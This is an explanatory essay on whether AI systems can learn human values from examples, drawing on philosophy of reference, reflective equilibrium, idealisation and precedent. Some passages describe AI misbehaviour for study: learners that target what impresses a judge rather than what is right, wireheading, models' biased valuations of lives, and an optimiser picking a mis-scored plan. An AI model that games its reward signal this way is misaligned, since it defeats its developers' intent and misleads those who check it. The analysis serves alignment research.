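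*Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) discusses a similar puzzle about a frog that snaps at a small metal ball. The frog's brain may have represented the ball as a fly, as food, or only as a dark moving spot, and everything the frog has done so far fits all three. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Petersen suggests that richer connections with the world rule out some of these interpretations. If the frog snaps only when it also senses warmth, "dark moving spot" is no longer enough to explain its behaviour. If it leaves a pond where it keeps catching metal balls and looks for a pond with more flies, "fly" becomes a much better explanation.

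For the same reason, he proposes giving AI systems several simple rewards. A system rewarded only for seeing paperclips might be satisfied with a photograph of them. If it is also rewarded for the feel of wire and the tinkle of falling clips, its goal is more plausibly paperclips themselves. In the promise example, a learner could combine the judge's verdicts with her explanations and her apologies for breaking her own promises. This would rule out many wrong interpretations, but not "whatever makes this judge react in these ways", because that fits every reaction she has.

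### The property behind the word

In 1988, the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a theory of reference that depends less on the initial pointing. Horgan and Timmons (1996) report in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* that, on this theory, a word refers to a property if whatever causes people to use the word tends, over time, to make what they say with it approximately true of that property. Boyd says that the property *regulates* the use of the word. For example, contact with H2O keeps correcting what people say about water. Similarly, "right" would refer to whatever natural property keeps correcting our moral opinions. Another philosopher, David Brink, suggests that moral properties concern what people need to survive and flourish.

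Bad examples do less damage on this theory, because reference depends on the long-run tendency, not on a first batch of samples. Boyd holds that Newton's followers were talking about mass even though they were badly wrong about space and time. People who defended slavery or the divine right of kings could likewise have been talking about rightness, even though self-interest distorted their views.

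A finite set of verdicts then no longer fixes what a value word refers to, which is a disadvantage for a learner. Two communities might have judged every broken promise so far in the same way and still refer to different properties, because different things would correct their future judgements. A learner would need to know both the verdicts and why people gave them.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons devised the best-known objection to Boyd's theory, a moral version of Putnam's thought experiment:

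1. On Earth, suppose, the property of maximising overall happiness regulates people's use of "right".
2. On Moral Twin Earth, people also have a word "right", which plays the same part in their lives. They use it to decide what to do, and they resent people who don't do what is "right". But a different property regulates it, that of following a principle one could will everybody to follow.
3. Someone breaks a promise. This makes people slightly happier overall, but he could not will everyone to break promises in such circumstances. An Earthling says he was right, and her twin says he was not.
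4. On Boyd's theory, the two words refer to different properties, so both speakers can be correct, like two people who disagree about "the president" but live in different countries.
5. Yet the Earthling and her twin seem to disagree about the same thing, so the theory must be wrong.

An apparent disagreement about what is "right" seems to remain even when each side knows exactly which property regulates the other's use of the word, whereas an apparent disagreement about "water" disappears once both sides learn some chemistry.

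Horgan and Timmons think a real disagreement may raise the same problem as the imagined planet. They cite Putnam's account of his disagreement with a colleague who believed that all government spending on welfare was morally wrong. Both men were accomplished philosophers who had thought hard about the question, and Horgan and Timmons doubt that further thought would have led them to agree. If different properties regulated their judgements, Boyd's theory would imply that the two men meant different things by "wrong" and weren't really disagreeing, which is hard to believe.

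The objection matters for teaching values because a system might learn from Earth's judgements exactly what Earth's word refers to and still, according to the people of Moral Twin Earth, be wrong about what is right. Those people would not seem to be confused about language.

Väyrynen replies in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that critics have overlooked a condition in Boyd's theory. A community's word refers to moral goodness only if some of its members are fairly good at finding out about goodness. If the two communities keep reasoning and their views converge, and not by luck, then the same property probably regulated both words from the start, so the communities really did disagree about it. If their views never converge, at least one community is failing to approach the truth about goodness, perhaps because its word plays a different role, its early beliefs were too far off,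 or its methods are unsuitable. Väyrynen argues that in each of these cases it is no longer clear that the two words refer to the same thing.

Väyrynen's reply weakens the objection, but it will probably not persuade someone who still sees a disagreement between communities that never converge. The reply also makes reference depend on where a community's reasoning would eventually lead, which nobody can infer from the community's judgements so far. Other defenders of Boyd question the intuition that there is a disagreement, and Horgan and Timmons answer one such attempt in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

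*Good on Twin Earth* suggests instead that moral words refer to kinds that matter *normatively*, rather than to the kinds that matter in scientific explanation. Its reason is that we defer to scientists about what water is, but we don't think we should defer to them about what is right. We change our minds about rightness when we change our moral theory. If moral words refer to normative kinds, Earthlings and their twins might be arguing about the same one. But a learner would need some moral theory to recognise which kinds matter normatively, so it could not start with examples alone.

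### Properties that are easier to mean

Lewis's idea that natural properties are better candidates for what a word refers to, known as *reference magnetism*, suggests another solution. Mark van Roojen and others have applied it to morality. If one moral property is much more natural than its rivals, both communities may refer to it even though they use the word differently. The Earthling and her twin would then disagree about a single property, and at least one would be wrong. A learner that favoured natural properties would also need fewer examples and could tolerate some bad ones.

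Because more natural properties tend to have shorter definitions, simplicity would, oddly, become evidence about right and wrong. A short moral theory would have an advantage over a long one even if the long one fitted people's judgements slightly better.

Clarke-Doane (2026) makes a more fundamental criticism in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*. He borrows an example from Matti Eklund, in which two communities apply "tasty" to different foods. One community's word happens to match a more natural property, because everything its members like contains a certain chemical element. Nobody would conclude that they have better taste. Similarly, if maximising happiness were the most natural property that "right" could refer to, this might tell us what the word means without giving us any reason to maximise happiness.

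Clarke-Doane takes this further by supposing that we know we ought to kill one person to save five, and also know that we "ought-twin" not to, where "ought-twin" is the other community's word. We would still have to decide which to act on. Saying that we ought to do what we ought to do doesn't help, because we also ought-twin to do what we ought-twin to do. The argument does not depend on how words get their reference, so if it works, it applies to Boyd's and Zagzebski's accounts too. It means that attaching a system to the correct property would leave open whether we want the system to act on it, though it does not show that the property we refer to is a bad guide.

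Eklund has explored the idea that a moral word's role in guiding action determines what it refers to. Any two words with that role would then refer to the same thing, which would explain directly why the Earthling and her twin disagree. Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, argue that we should reject this idea. If the idea were true, the examples would not fix the meaning of "right" at all, though they could still be evidence of what is right.

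### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed an empirical counterpart to eligibility. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that different learners in the same world tend to form the same concepts, because a few summaries carry nearly all the information that is useful at a distance. A balloon contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room needs only a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, to predict how it will behave. A person, a machine and an alien would all have reason to track these quantities.

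Wentworth and David Lorell have given the idea a mathematical form. Suppose we flip a biased coin 1,000 times and split the flips into two batches of 500. The coin's bias is a natural summary of the flips because it meets two conditions. Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing more about one batch from the other, and either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias, with a typical error of about two percentage points. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if two learners make the same predictions about what they will observe, and each has a summary that meets both conditions, then each can work out the other's summary from its own. The theorem does not establish which everyday concepts meet the conditions.

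A few examples may come close to fixing what "tree" refers to, since any few trees reveal much about the rest. Wentworth points out that a baby learns the word from far too few examples to rule out all the other ways of classifying things. He infers that the baby must already have had something like the category, and needed the examples only to learn which category the word named. He also expects that people isolated from the rest of humanity for thousands of years would have a word for trees if they lived among them.

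Much of the experimental evidence also concerns physical objects. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared models trained on pictures with models trained on text. Using captioned pictures, they checked whether the pictures that a vision model treated as similar had captions that a language model treated as similar. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers leave open whether this indicates strong or weak agreement. Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked AI models millions of times to pick the odd one out of three objects, drawn from a set of 1,854. The dimensions that best explained the models' choices were similar to those that explain people's choices.

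Models agree less when compared neuron by neuron. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared language models that differed only in their random starting points, and found that 1% to 5% of their neurons consistently responded to the same inputs. This probably understates how much the models had in common, because a model can spread one concept over many neurons.

Researchers have paid less attention to values. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and found that the preferences of more capable models were more alike. But those preferences included valuing the lives of people from some countries above those of people from others, which few people would endorse. The models were also trained on largely the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that the world itself leads learners to particular values.

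### Trees, cats and values

Pointing at examples can fix what "cat" refers to, but it might not work for value words. A cat's features predict one another, so the concept is useful to anyone who observes cats. Knowing whether an act is fair mostly helps an observer predict how people will respond to it. A Martian in a forest without people would have a use for "tree" but none for "fair". If the Martian wanted to predict people, it would need to know what each group *calls* fair, which may differ from what is fair.

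Value words are also easier to confuse with similar concepts. A few pictures are enough to teach "cat" partly because few other useful categories contain nearly the same things. But "what is right", "what this judge calls right" and "what would impress this judge" agree on most examples, and all three could be natural concepts that a learner already has. As with the direct translator and the human simulator, a learner that has the right concept can still attach the word to the wrong one.

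In a forum discussion, Wentworth defended the view that "human values" is a natural and precise notion, much as "flower" is. A critic asked whether an acorn, a seedling or a log without its bark is a tree. Different cultures would give different answers, and so might the same person on different occasions, so the critic suggested that "tree" may not refer to any one thing. Wentworth replied that a category can be precise without sharp edges. A cluster of data points can have a mean of exactly 3.55 and a variance of exactly 2.08 even if it is unclear whether some points belong to it. He added that a single concept covering both saplings and logs is more useful than two, because people can learn about saplings by examining logs.

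The critic still objected that, with limited data, the clusters a learner finds depend on how it describes the data, and that we can't say a method of learning values "performs well" without already having some notion of those values. Wentworth agreed that an arbitrary learner would fail with realistic amounts of data. But he wants a learner to aim at the pattern that a person's idea of her values approaches as she learns more, rather than copy her present idea. This is very close to Boyd's theory and invites the same objection. Wentworth was considering one person at a time, and if different people's ideas approach different patterns, examples from all of them will point at several patterns.

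In another forum exchange, one participant thought examples could convey values, because children pick up values from what they see around them. The participant argued that human values can't be mostly built in, since humanity has produced both Jains, who try not to harm even insects, and the Mongols of Genghis Khan's time. Developers could therefore, on this view, collect a large set of human preferences and train a system to predict people's judgements.

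His opponent answered that such a system would learn what people *say* about their values. She used "values" to mean what people are really aiming at, which may differ from what they say because people often hide what they want or don't know it. We can easily check whether a robot has washed the dishes without breaking them, but we have no list of people's true values to check a system against. The two disagreed partly about what "values" means. Predicting what people would say may be enough for a system that has to follow a community's public standards of honesty, but not for one that has to work out what its members actually want.

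The example of the Jains and the Mongols supports the claim that people learn many of their values from those around them. It is also evidence against the idea that everyone who faces the same world will form the same values. A Jain and a Mongol would have agreed about which animals were horses, and probably about which acts were killings, but not about how much a killing mattered.

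## Can repeated revision of judgements reach an ideal?

A Jain and a Mongol who disagreed about killing might each have changed their minds on reflection. If reflection led everyone to the same standard, a learner could start with people's ordinary, imperfect judgements and follow the corrections they make on reflection.

The best-known procedure of this kind is *reflective equilibrium*. Goodman described it in the same book as grue, as a way of justifying rules of inference. We amend a rule if it leads to a conclusion we are unwilling to accept, and we reject a conclusion if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. The American philosopher John Rawls gave the method its name and applied it to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It has four steps:

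1. Collect *considered judgements*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, these come from people who are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain from the answer.
2. Propose principles that fit the judgements and explain them.
3. Where a principle and a judgement clash, revise whichever is less credible.
4. Repeat until nothing clashes.

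Rawls distinguished two versions of reflective equilibrium. In the *narrow* version, people look for principles that match their initial judgements and change those judgements only slightly. In the *wide* version, which he preferred, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Any judgement may then change, including the ones they were surest of.

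### The same cases in two orders

Suppose the promise judge starts with the principle that a breach is right if and only if it prevents serious harm. She then considers three cases:

- *The lunch.* A woman misses a promised lunch to help the victim of a road accident when nobody else is there. The judge thinks this was right.
- *The party.* A man cancels a promised visit to a friend because he has had a better invitation. She thinks this was wrong.
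- *The lift.* A man breaks a promise to babysit so that he can drive a badly injured neighbour to hospital, although another neighbour had offered to take her. The judge thinks this was wrong too.

Her principle matches her verdicts on the lunch and the party, but it implies that the man who gave the lift was right. To settle the conflict with her own verdict on the lift, she has to compare how credible the two are. Suppose the principle starts with one point and gains another for each case where it matches her verdict, and her verdict on the lift is worth two points.

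If she takes the lunch and the party first, her principle has three points by the time she reaches the lift, so she drops her verdict and decides that the man was right. If she starts with the lift, her principle has only one point, so she adds "and no other way was open" to it. The amended principle then matches her verdicts on the lunch and the party.

Both results are stable, because going through the cases again produces no new conflicts. But the two principles disagree about eight of the 32 kinds of broken promise, those in which breaking the promise prevented serious harm that could have been prevented another way. If the two-condition rule is her real standard, she has moved away from it by following the first order, and nothing in her final beliefs shows this.

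She could avoid the problem by considering all three cases at once. Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun built a formal model of reflective equilibrium in which every case is available from the start. It scores a position by how well the theory accounts for the person's commitments, how systematic the theory is, and how faithful the commitments are to the initial ones. The order of the cases no longer matters, but the result still depends on how these criteria are weighted. For example, suppose the judge counts one point against a principle for each condition and m points for each verdict it gets wrong. The original principle then has 1 + m points against it and the amended one has 2, so she will choose the amended one only if m is greater than 1. The three cases do not determine what m should be.

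### Four ways it can end

Repeated revision may converge on the right standard, converge on one that is coherent but wrong, or never converge. If it does converge, the standard it reaches may depend on the judge's initial judgements.

The main argument for expecting revision to reach *the right standard* is that scattered mistakes tend to conflict with everything else a person believes. Suppose the judge gives all 32 verdicts, makes one mistake, and accepts only principles that are lists of conditions, of which there are 243. The correct list disagrees with one of her verdicts, and every other list disagrees with at least three. If she chooses the list that disagrees with the fewest verdicts, she will find the correct one and fix her mistake. This works only if her mistakes are rare and the right standard is one of the 243 lists. The argument also fails for systematic errors, because mistakes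 with a common cause can support one another.

Wide reflective equilibrium adds a further check, much as Whitworth's third metal plate exposed a curve that two matching plates could hide. For the check to be a real one, the philosopher Norman Daniels required the background theories to rest on different judgements from those that support the principle. If the judge defends her principle about promises with a theory of trust that she believes only because it fits her verdicts on promises, the theory gives the principle no extra support. It could give extra support if she based it on evidence about how people cooperate.

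Agreement between principles and judgements does not by itself rule out a coherent but wrong standard. Each of the 243 lists is in equilibrium for somebody whose verdicts match it. Starting from considered judgements helps only a little because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can be well placed to judge, want to judge well, and still be confident of something grossly mistaken. Rawls also suggested leaving out judgements in which people have little confidence. That could make matters worse for someone with far-right convictions who also feels a faint, uncertain attraction to equality and liberty, because those hesitant judgements may be her best, and reflection might have found principles to support them. Some philosophers would exclude all unjustified beliefs at the start, but most defenders of the method refuse because they think reflection is how we find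 out which beliefs are justified.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue that people may reach different equilibria because they start from different judgements. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, argue that people may diverge even when they start from the same judgements. They describe four responses to a clash between a principle and an intuition about a case: ignore the intuition, put the case off until later, change the principle, or change how strictly cases have to fit it. One person may ignore an intuition while another with identical beliefs changes a principle. Both can be following the method correctly, yet their later reflections may diverge.

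To test this, Baumgaertner and Lassiter wrote a computer simulation in which cases are strings of yes/no features, like the 32 kinds of broken promise. They made sure that every simulated person would reach an equilibrium, but a community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria. Its members could diverge even when they had a lot in common, such as shared intuitions, the same initial rules and similar ways of handling clashes. The simulated people did not talk to one another, and the researchers suspect that conversation produces much of the agreement in real communities. This fits Wittgenstein's emphasis on training and correction, but conversation might just as easily lead people to agree on a mistake.

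The simulation provides no evidence about failure to converge, because its design excluded that outcome for individuals. But a judge could fail to converge if she were always most impressed by whatever she considered last. She would give up her verdict on the lift after reading a defence of her principle, take it back after meeting the let-down parents, and continue like this forever. Wide reflective equilibrium also asks people to consider every plausible principle and every argument. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish, and the process has no natural end because philosophers keep producing more of both.

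### What a better-informed judge would say

If real reflection is too short and too dependent on luck, one could define the standard by what people *would* judge after ideal reflection. Philosophers call these *ideal-advisor* or *ideal-observer* theories. Peter Railton's 1986 version concerns what is good for a particular person. He imagines a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed version of him, Lonnie-Plus, would want him to drink clear fluids instead, so on Railton's view clear fluids are good for him.

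Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want *for Lonnie*, not for himself. This matters because well-informed people have different needs from less informed ones. For example, Lonnie-Plus has no use for a doctor's advice, but he would want Lonnie to take it.

In 2004 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for whole populations as a goal for a very powerful AI system. Humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* is what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The system would extrapolate our wishes in the way we would wish, and act on the results where they converge and fit together.

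Aiming for the verdicts of the judge's ideal self would make better use of a finite set of judgements than copying them would, because it would discard mistakes such as the verdict on the staged rescue. But a learner would have to predict the ideal self's verdicts from the judge's actual ones and a model of how she would change, and it could not check its predictions against the ideal self's own verdicts.

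One ideal self may also be unable to know everything relevant. In the 1990s David Sobel and Connie Rosati objected that full information about a life includes what it is like to live it, and that living one life can make a person unable to appreciate another. Someone who has experienced every modern convenience cannot learn what a traditional Amish life is like for a person who has never known anything else. If the ideal self has to have the experiences one after another, the order may matter, as it did with the lunch and the lift.

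### Choosing the idealisation

In his 2021 essay "On the limits of idealized values", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more general objection to the view that a person ought to value whatever an idealised version of her would value. There are many ways to idealise a person, they may give different results, and her present attitudes may not determine which of them is correct.

In the promise example, we could inform the judge by having her spend a year with people whom others have let down, or a year with rescue workers. Both would give her true and relevant information, but the first might make her stricter about broken promises and the second more lenient. If we gave her both years, we would have to decide which should come first, how vivid each should be, and whether a change in her was insight or damage. Those decisions call for the same sort of judgement that the idealisation was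 supposed to replace.

One reply is to let the person choose her own idealisation, and Yudkowsky's definition includes a clause to this effect. But her present choice may be mistaken, and we would already need an idealisation to find out what her ideal self would choose. We could look for an idealisation that the resulting self endorses, but several might pass that test, since the strict judge and the lenient judge might each approve of the process that produced her.

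We could instead rely only on conclusions that every reasonable idealisation supports. This seems the most useful reply in practice, since almost any version of the judge would condemn breaking a promise out of spite. Someone must still decide which idealisations are reasonable, though a rough answer may be enough for easy cases. The reply may give no answer in hard cases, such as how much the promiser's gain matters.

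Someone who thinks values are independent of judgement can reply that one idealisation may be better evidence about those values than another. But then idealisations too have the problem of the untested thermometer, because we would need an independent way to check their accuracy.

Carlsmith concludes that people can choose to treat certain hypothetical versions of themselves as authorities, but that those versions have no authority otherwise. He thinks people must at some point decide what to value instead of trying to discover what another self would say. If he is right, idealisation can still correct many mistakes that people already recognise as mistakes, such as Lonnie's. But where reasonable idealisations disagree, a learner has no complete ideal to find, because part of the standard does not exist until people decide.

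### Correction at every level

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, tries to do without a fixed procedure of idealisation. His research agenda, *Learning Normativity* (2020), starts from the way children learn a language. Adults make mistakes, nobody can state all the rules of grammar, and the rules people can state have exceptions. Children still learn to speak correctly, and they learn to recognise some of the adults' mistakes. No single source, such as a grammar book, a recording of ordinary speech or a speaker's opinion, is the final authority on what is correct.

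Demski wants AI systems to learn what they ought to do in the same way. Training normally relies on a *loss function*, a formula that scores the learner's mistakes. He assumes that no loss function is perfect and that no piece of human feedback is certainly right. A learner could be uncertain about its values and use feedback to improve them, but it would then need a method for interpreting the feedback, and that method could be wrong as well. The judge might therefore need to make three kinds of correction:

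- of the learner's *values*: "That breach was wrong";
- of how it *reads feedback*: "I am too harsh late at night, so give those verdicts less weight";
- of how it *learns to read feedback*: "You are too quick to blame tiredness whenever my verdict surprises you."

The list of levels could continue forever, but people can comment on only a few of them. Demski therefore wants lessons from one level to carry over to the others. For example, a learner that finds out hurried judgements are unreliable could apply this lesson to the judge's verdicts and to her comments on how to interpret them.

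He also wants people to be able to correct the learner's reasoning, even when its answers look fine. In the example of the diamond in the vault, raters who could see how the reporter reached its answers could reject a human simulator directly, even if it fitted all their labels. Ruling out one bad hypothesis at a time would leave countless variants, so the learner has to generalise from the corrections. The part of the system that handles corrections must itself be open to correction, or any fault there would be permanent.

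The follow-up essay *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* explains that people who write a loss function usually intend it as a rough guide to good outcomes, but a system optimises it as if it were exactly right. A learner of Demski's kind could recover from that error and from errors in the feedback. It would still need normative assumptions, but its users could revise them later, so the developers would not have to get them all right at the start.

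The agenda describes what such a learner should do, but nobody has yet shown how to build one that does all of it. Demski's own sketch used *quantilisers*, systems that pick at random from the best few per cent of a set of fairly safe options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. He concluded that the sketch did not meet his requirement that a learner be able to reinterpret past feedback, and that a fault at the top of its hierarchy might not be corrected.

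Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda with two colleagues, points out that a system that judges its own learning depends heavily on its initial assumptions, and that such systems may reach different conclusions, which is again the problem of starting points. He also questions the comparison with language, which has no single standard of correct use. Journalists and novelists, for instance, treat facts very differently. Honesty and fairness may also lack a single standard.

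The freedom to reinterpret feedback can also lead a learner to explain away corrections that the judge meant. Taking every correction literally would prevent this but would preserve her mistakes. Under Demski's requirements, the learner must balance these two risks, and it has to find the right balance using feedback that it can also misread.

### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried a more modest kind of revision with real people. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, they recruited 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another was from a parent whose son would not do his homework, and the third asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

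The language model GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If someone replied with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made in their own lives and what they had paid attention to. It summarised the interview on a *values card*, a short list of things that a person attends to because they matter in themselves. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for meeting an old friend may check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second consideration would go on the card. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

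GPT-4 then wrote stories about imaginary people who had moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. Here one value is *wiser* than another in a given context if somebody who learns to live by it no longer needs the other, because it makes clear what was important about the other or balances it with something else that matters. Suppose a woman used to think she should always keep her word. She now thinks she should let people rely on her, which usually means keeping her word but sometimes means warning them early that she can't. Many people would say she had become wiser, because she has kept what mattered in the old value.

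When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for web search, which gives a value a high score if arrows lead to it from other values with high scores. A vote that A is wiser than B therefore also raises C's score if other people think C is wiser than A.

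The graph doesn't require anyone to describe a perfect value, because each arrow records a single improvement, such as the change in how Murdoch's M saw her daughter-in-law. The graph also records context, which can show that two people who seem to disagree have different situations in mind.

Klingefjord and colleagues report encouraging results:

- 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, after seeing a value that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise.
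- The graph contained only one small cycle, in which the arrows led back to where they started.
- Among participants who had considered or had an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". It rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.
- Participants were as likely to endorse values that came from a different question (38.3% of the time) as values that came from their own (38.2%).

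The approval figures show that people found the process fair, but they don't show that it found wiser values. The near absence of cycles is also weaker evidence than it seems. The 100 arrows connect at most 100 of the 3,570 possible pairs of values, and three arrows in a triangle would form a cycle only a quarter of the time even if their directions were random. The result about informed autonomy is more interesting because it suggests that the method can pick up relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance, but it is a single example.

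The biggest worry is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants then said whether it was one. A persuasive story in the opposite direction might have won a majority too. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the outcome, and suggest using accounts of real people's changes of mind instead. They also accept that their sample doesn't show whether the method would work in countries such as Nigeria or China, and that some conflicts may have no value that balances both sides.

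They prefer their method to coherent extrapolated volition because people can inspect the graph and trace each value to the participants who supplied it. They think a more intelligent system could later add its own arrows to the graph for people to check. This would extrapolate human values in small steps, each of which people could reject. It would work only as long as people could still distinguish a gain in wisdom from a persuasive account of one.

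### Deciding one case at a time

Courts that follow precedent have long revised standards without first agreeing on their final form. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that judges and AI developers face the same problem, since both must use past decisions to guide future ones that nobody can foresee. He draws on the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who held that a general rule has a clear core and an uncertain fringe. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly excludes cars, but someone has to decide whether it excludes bicycles. Each decision helps settle the next, and over time the decisions fill out the rule's meaning.

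Suppose a court hears disputes about broken promises. Everyone agrees that preventing harm, having no other way and giving notice can only count in favour of a breach, and that writing and gain can only count against it. The court must treat a new breach as right if the case for it is at least as strong as in a breach it has already called right, and as wrong if the case is no stronger than in one it has already called wrong. Three decisions then go a long way:

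1. A breach prevented serious harm and no other way was open, but the promise was in writing and the promiser gave no notice. He gained nothing. The court calls it right, which settles four kinds of case.
2. A breach had everything in its favour except that another way was open. The court calls it wrong, which settles all 16 kinds in which another way was open.
3. A breach had everything in its favour except that it prevented no serious harm. The court calls it wrong, which settles eight more.

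The court has now settled 28 of the 32 kinds of case without stating a rule. In the other four, the breach prevented serious harm, nothing else would have prevented it, and the promiser gained. The court can leave these four undecided until somebody brings such a case.

The judges need not agree on their reasons, either. One may think the second breach was wrong because it damaged trust, and another because it disrespected the promisee. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorised agreement*, and thinks it allows people with different moral views to live under the same law. Raters with different values could therefore still give a developer usable precedents.

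A team at the University of Washington has begun to apply the idea to AI. According to Caputo, who has since started working with them, the team took legal questions from an online forum and from existing case studies. They asked legal experts which of several possible AI responses they preferred and what would change their minds. The experts named features such as the user's location and whether vulnerable people were involved. A language model then changed those features to produce variants of each case, for instance by making the user younger, and members of the public judged the responses to the variants. When Caputo wrote, the team had not yet used the cases to train a model.

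Precedent makes later decisions more predictable, but it doesn't necessarily make them better. It is partly meant to bind judges who disagree with earlier decisions, so an early mistake can spread. If the court had wrongly approved the second breach, for example, it would have had to approve any later breach with at least as much in its favour. Courts can overrule a precedent, but they need grounds other than precedent for deciding that it was mistaken. Ronald Dworkin, another American legal philosopher, thought judges should look for the interpretation that fits past decisions and shows the law in its best moral light. This resembles wide reflective equilibrium, and judges with different moral views may choose different interpretations.

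The court in the example progressed so quickly because everyone had already agreed which features counted and in which direction. A particularist would reject that agreement, since notice might count against a breach if the promiser gave it as a threat. Sunstein accepts that any two cases are alike in infinitely many ways, and that analogy alone cannot determine which similarities matter. In the Washington project, the experts decide which ones matter when they choose the features. Caputo objects that this choice narrows the range of views at the start, and that nobody can fully predict how a model will extend the cases to new ones.

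He proposes that the public choose general principles, a model generate difficult cases for each principle, and people judge the cases and explain their judgements. The explanations would give a learner evidence, missing from the verdicts alone, about which similarities people consider relevant. He warns that supplying this evidence through examples alone could require enough cases to cover nearly every possibility.

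## What happens when a learned value meets cases unlike its examples?

Suppose software assistants start making promises for people. A man's assistant tells his friend's assistant that the man will help with a house move on Saturday, but he doesn't turn up. All 20 of the judge's verdicts were about promises people made themselves, so the cases now need a sixth yes/no feature for whether an assistant made the promise on the promiser's behalf.

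This doubles the number of kinds of case from 32 to 64. The judge has given no verdict on twelve of the old kinds or on any of the 32 new ones, so the number of sortings that fit her verdicts rises from 4,096 (2^12) to about 17.6 trillion (2^44). She had judged a few written promises, but she has never judged a promise of the new sort, so her verdicts contain no evidence about whether the assistant matters.

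A learner that prefers the rule with the fewest features will ignore the fact that an assistant made the promise. It will classify eight of the new kinds of case as right and 24 as wrong, as it would if people had made the promises themselves. The judge might agree, but if she thinks that nobody is bound by a promise he didn't make himself, all 32 new kinds are right and the learner is wrong about 24. The convergence theorems don't apply, because they require the tested cases to come close to every possible case, and nobody could have tested these cases before such assistants existed.

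### When the features stop fitting

The five old features still made sense in that example, but new circumstances can make them uninformative or unclear too. If phones transcribe every conversation, every promise is in writing, so "in writing" no longer separates a solemn promise from a casual remark. If the promiser's assistant gave notice to the promisee's assistant, which filtered out the message as unimportant, it is unclear whether the promiser told the promisee beforehand.

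Stuart Armstrong calls this problem *model splintering*. A system describes the world by a set of features and expects some combinations of them more than others. Its model splinters when it has to replace those features or expectations, and a goal that its developers defined in the old terms may then have no clear meaning. The change may be as small as discovering an option the system didn't know it had, or as large as switching from describing the world in terms of people to describing it in terms of quantum fields.

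Splintering is a normal result of progress, because a more capable system has a better picture of the world. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong warns that things will go badly wrong if the system's picture changes while its goals keep their original, naive definitions. He thinks updating the goals along with the picture solves part of the alignment problem.

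### Extending a concept

Armstrong's proposed remedy is *concept extrapolation*, in which the system generates several ways of extending a concept to new cases, then chooses among them, with human guidance if necessary. The interview gives a toy example of the problem. In a set of pictures, every smiling person has the word "happy" written on the image, and everyone else has "sad". A classifier that uses the faces and one that uses the words will give the same label to every picture. Armstrong uses this as a small model of *wireheading*, in which a system pursues the signal of success instead of success itself. An ordinary classifier ends up with only one of the two rules. A system that kept both could detect that they give different labels to a smiling face marked "sad", and could request human guidance on that picture.

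For the promises that assistants make, a system might generate three candidates:

- *The assistant makes no difference.* Eight of the new kinds are right and 24 are wrong.
- *Such promises don't bind.* All 32 are right.
- *Such promises bind absolutely*, because otherwise nobody could rely on assistants. All 32 are wrong.

The second and third candidates disagree about every new kind of case, so a system that acted only where all its candidates agreed could not act on any of them yet. But two questions are enough to choose among the three candidates, one about a breach that was the only way to prevent serious harm and one about a breach that prevented none.

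The method still needs an inductive bias, because there are 2^32 ways to sort the new kinds and the system can list only a few. The bias can be less exact, though, because the judge's view has to be somewhere on the list but doesn't have to come first. A harder problem is that she may not have a view yet. She would then have to form one when asked, and her answer may depend on which candidates the system happened to show her.

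Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, reports some success on a test modelled on an old and probably untrue story. In the story, a classifier learned to detect cloudy weather instead of tanks because all the photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days. In the test, an algorithm called ACE told "tank" and "dark" apart. Armstrong adds that a good image model would probably pass it just by having seen plenty of tanks and forests, which would not show that the model could cope with anything new.

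### A small error and a large loss

Cases unlike the examples are most dangerous when a system searches for the highest-scoring plan, because a mistaken score can be higher than any accurate one.

Suppose a reward model scores plans from 0 to 1, and its developers test it on randomly drawn plans. It scores every plan correctly except one, which comes up once in 1,000 draws and is worth 0 but gets a score of 1. The average error is 0.001. But if the best of the other plans is worth 0.9, a system that always picks the highest-scoring plan will pick the bad one and get 0 instead of 0.9.

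The damage depends on how many plans the system considers. If it draws ten plans and takes the one with the highest score, it takes the bad plan about 1% of the time. That rises to about 10% with 100 draws, 63% with 1,000, and over 99% with 5,000. A tester who checks 100 random plans has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong.

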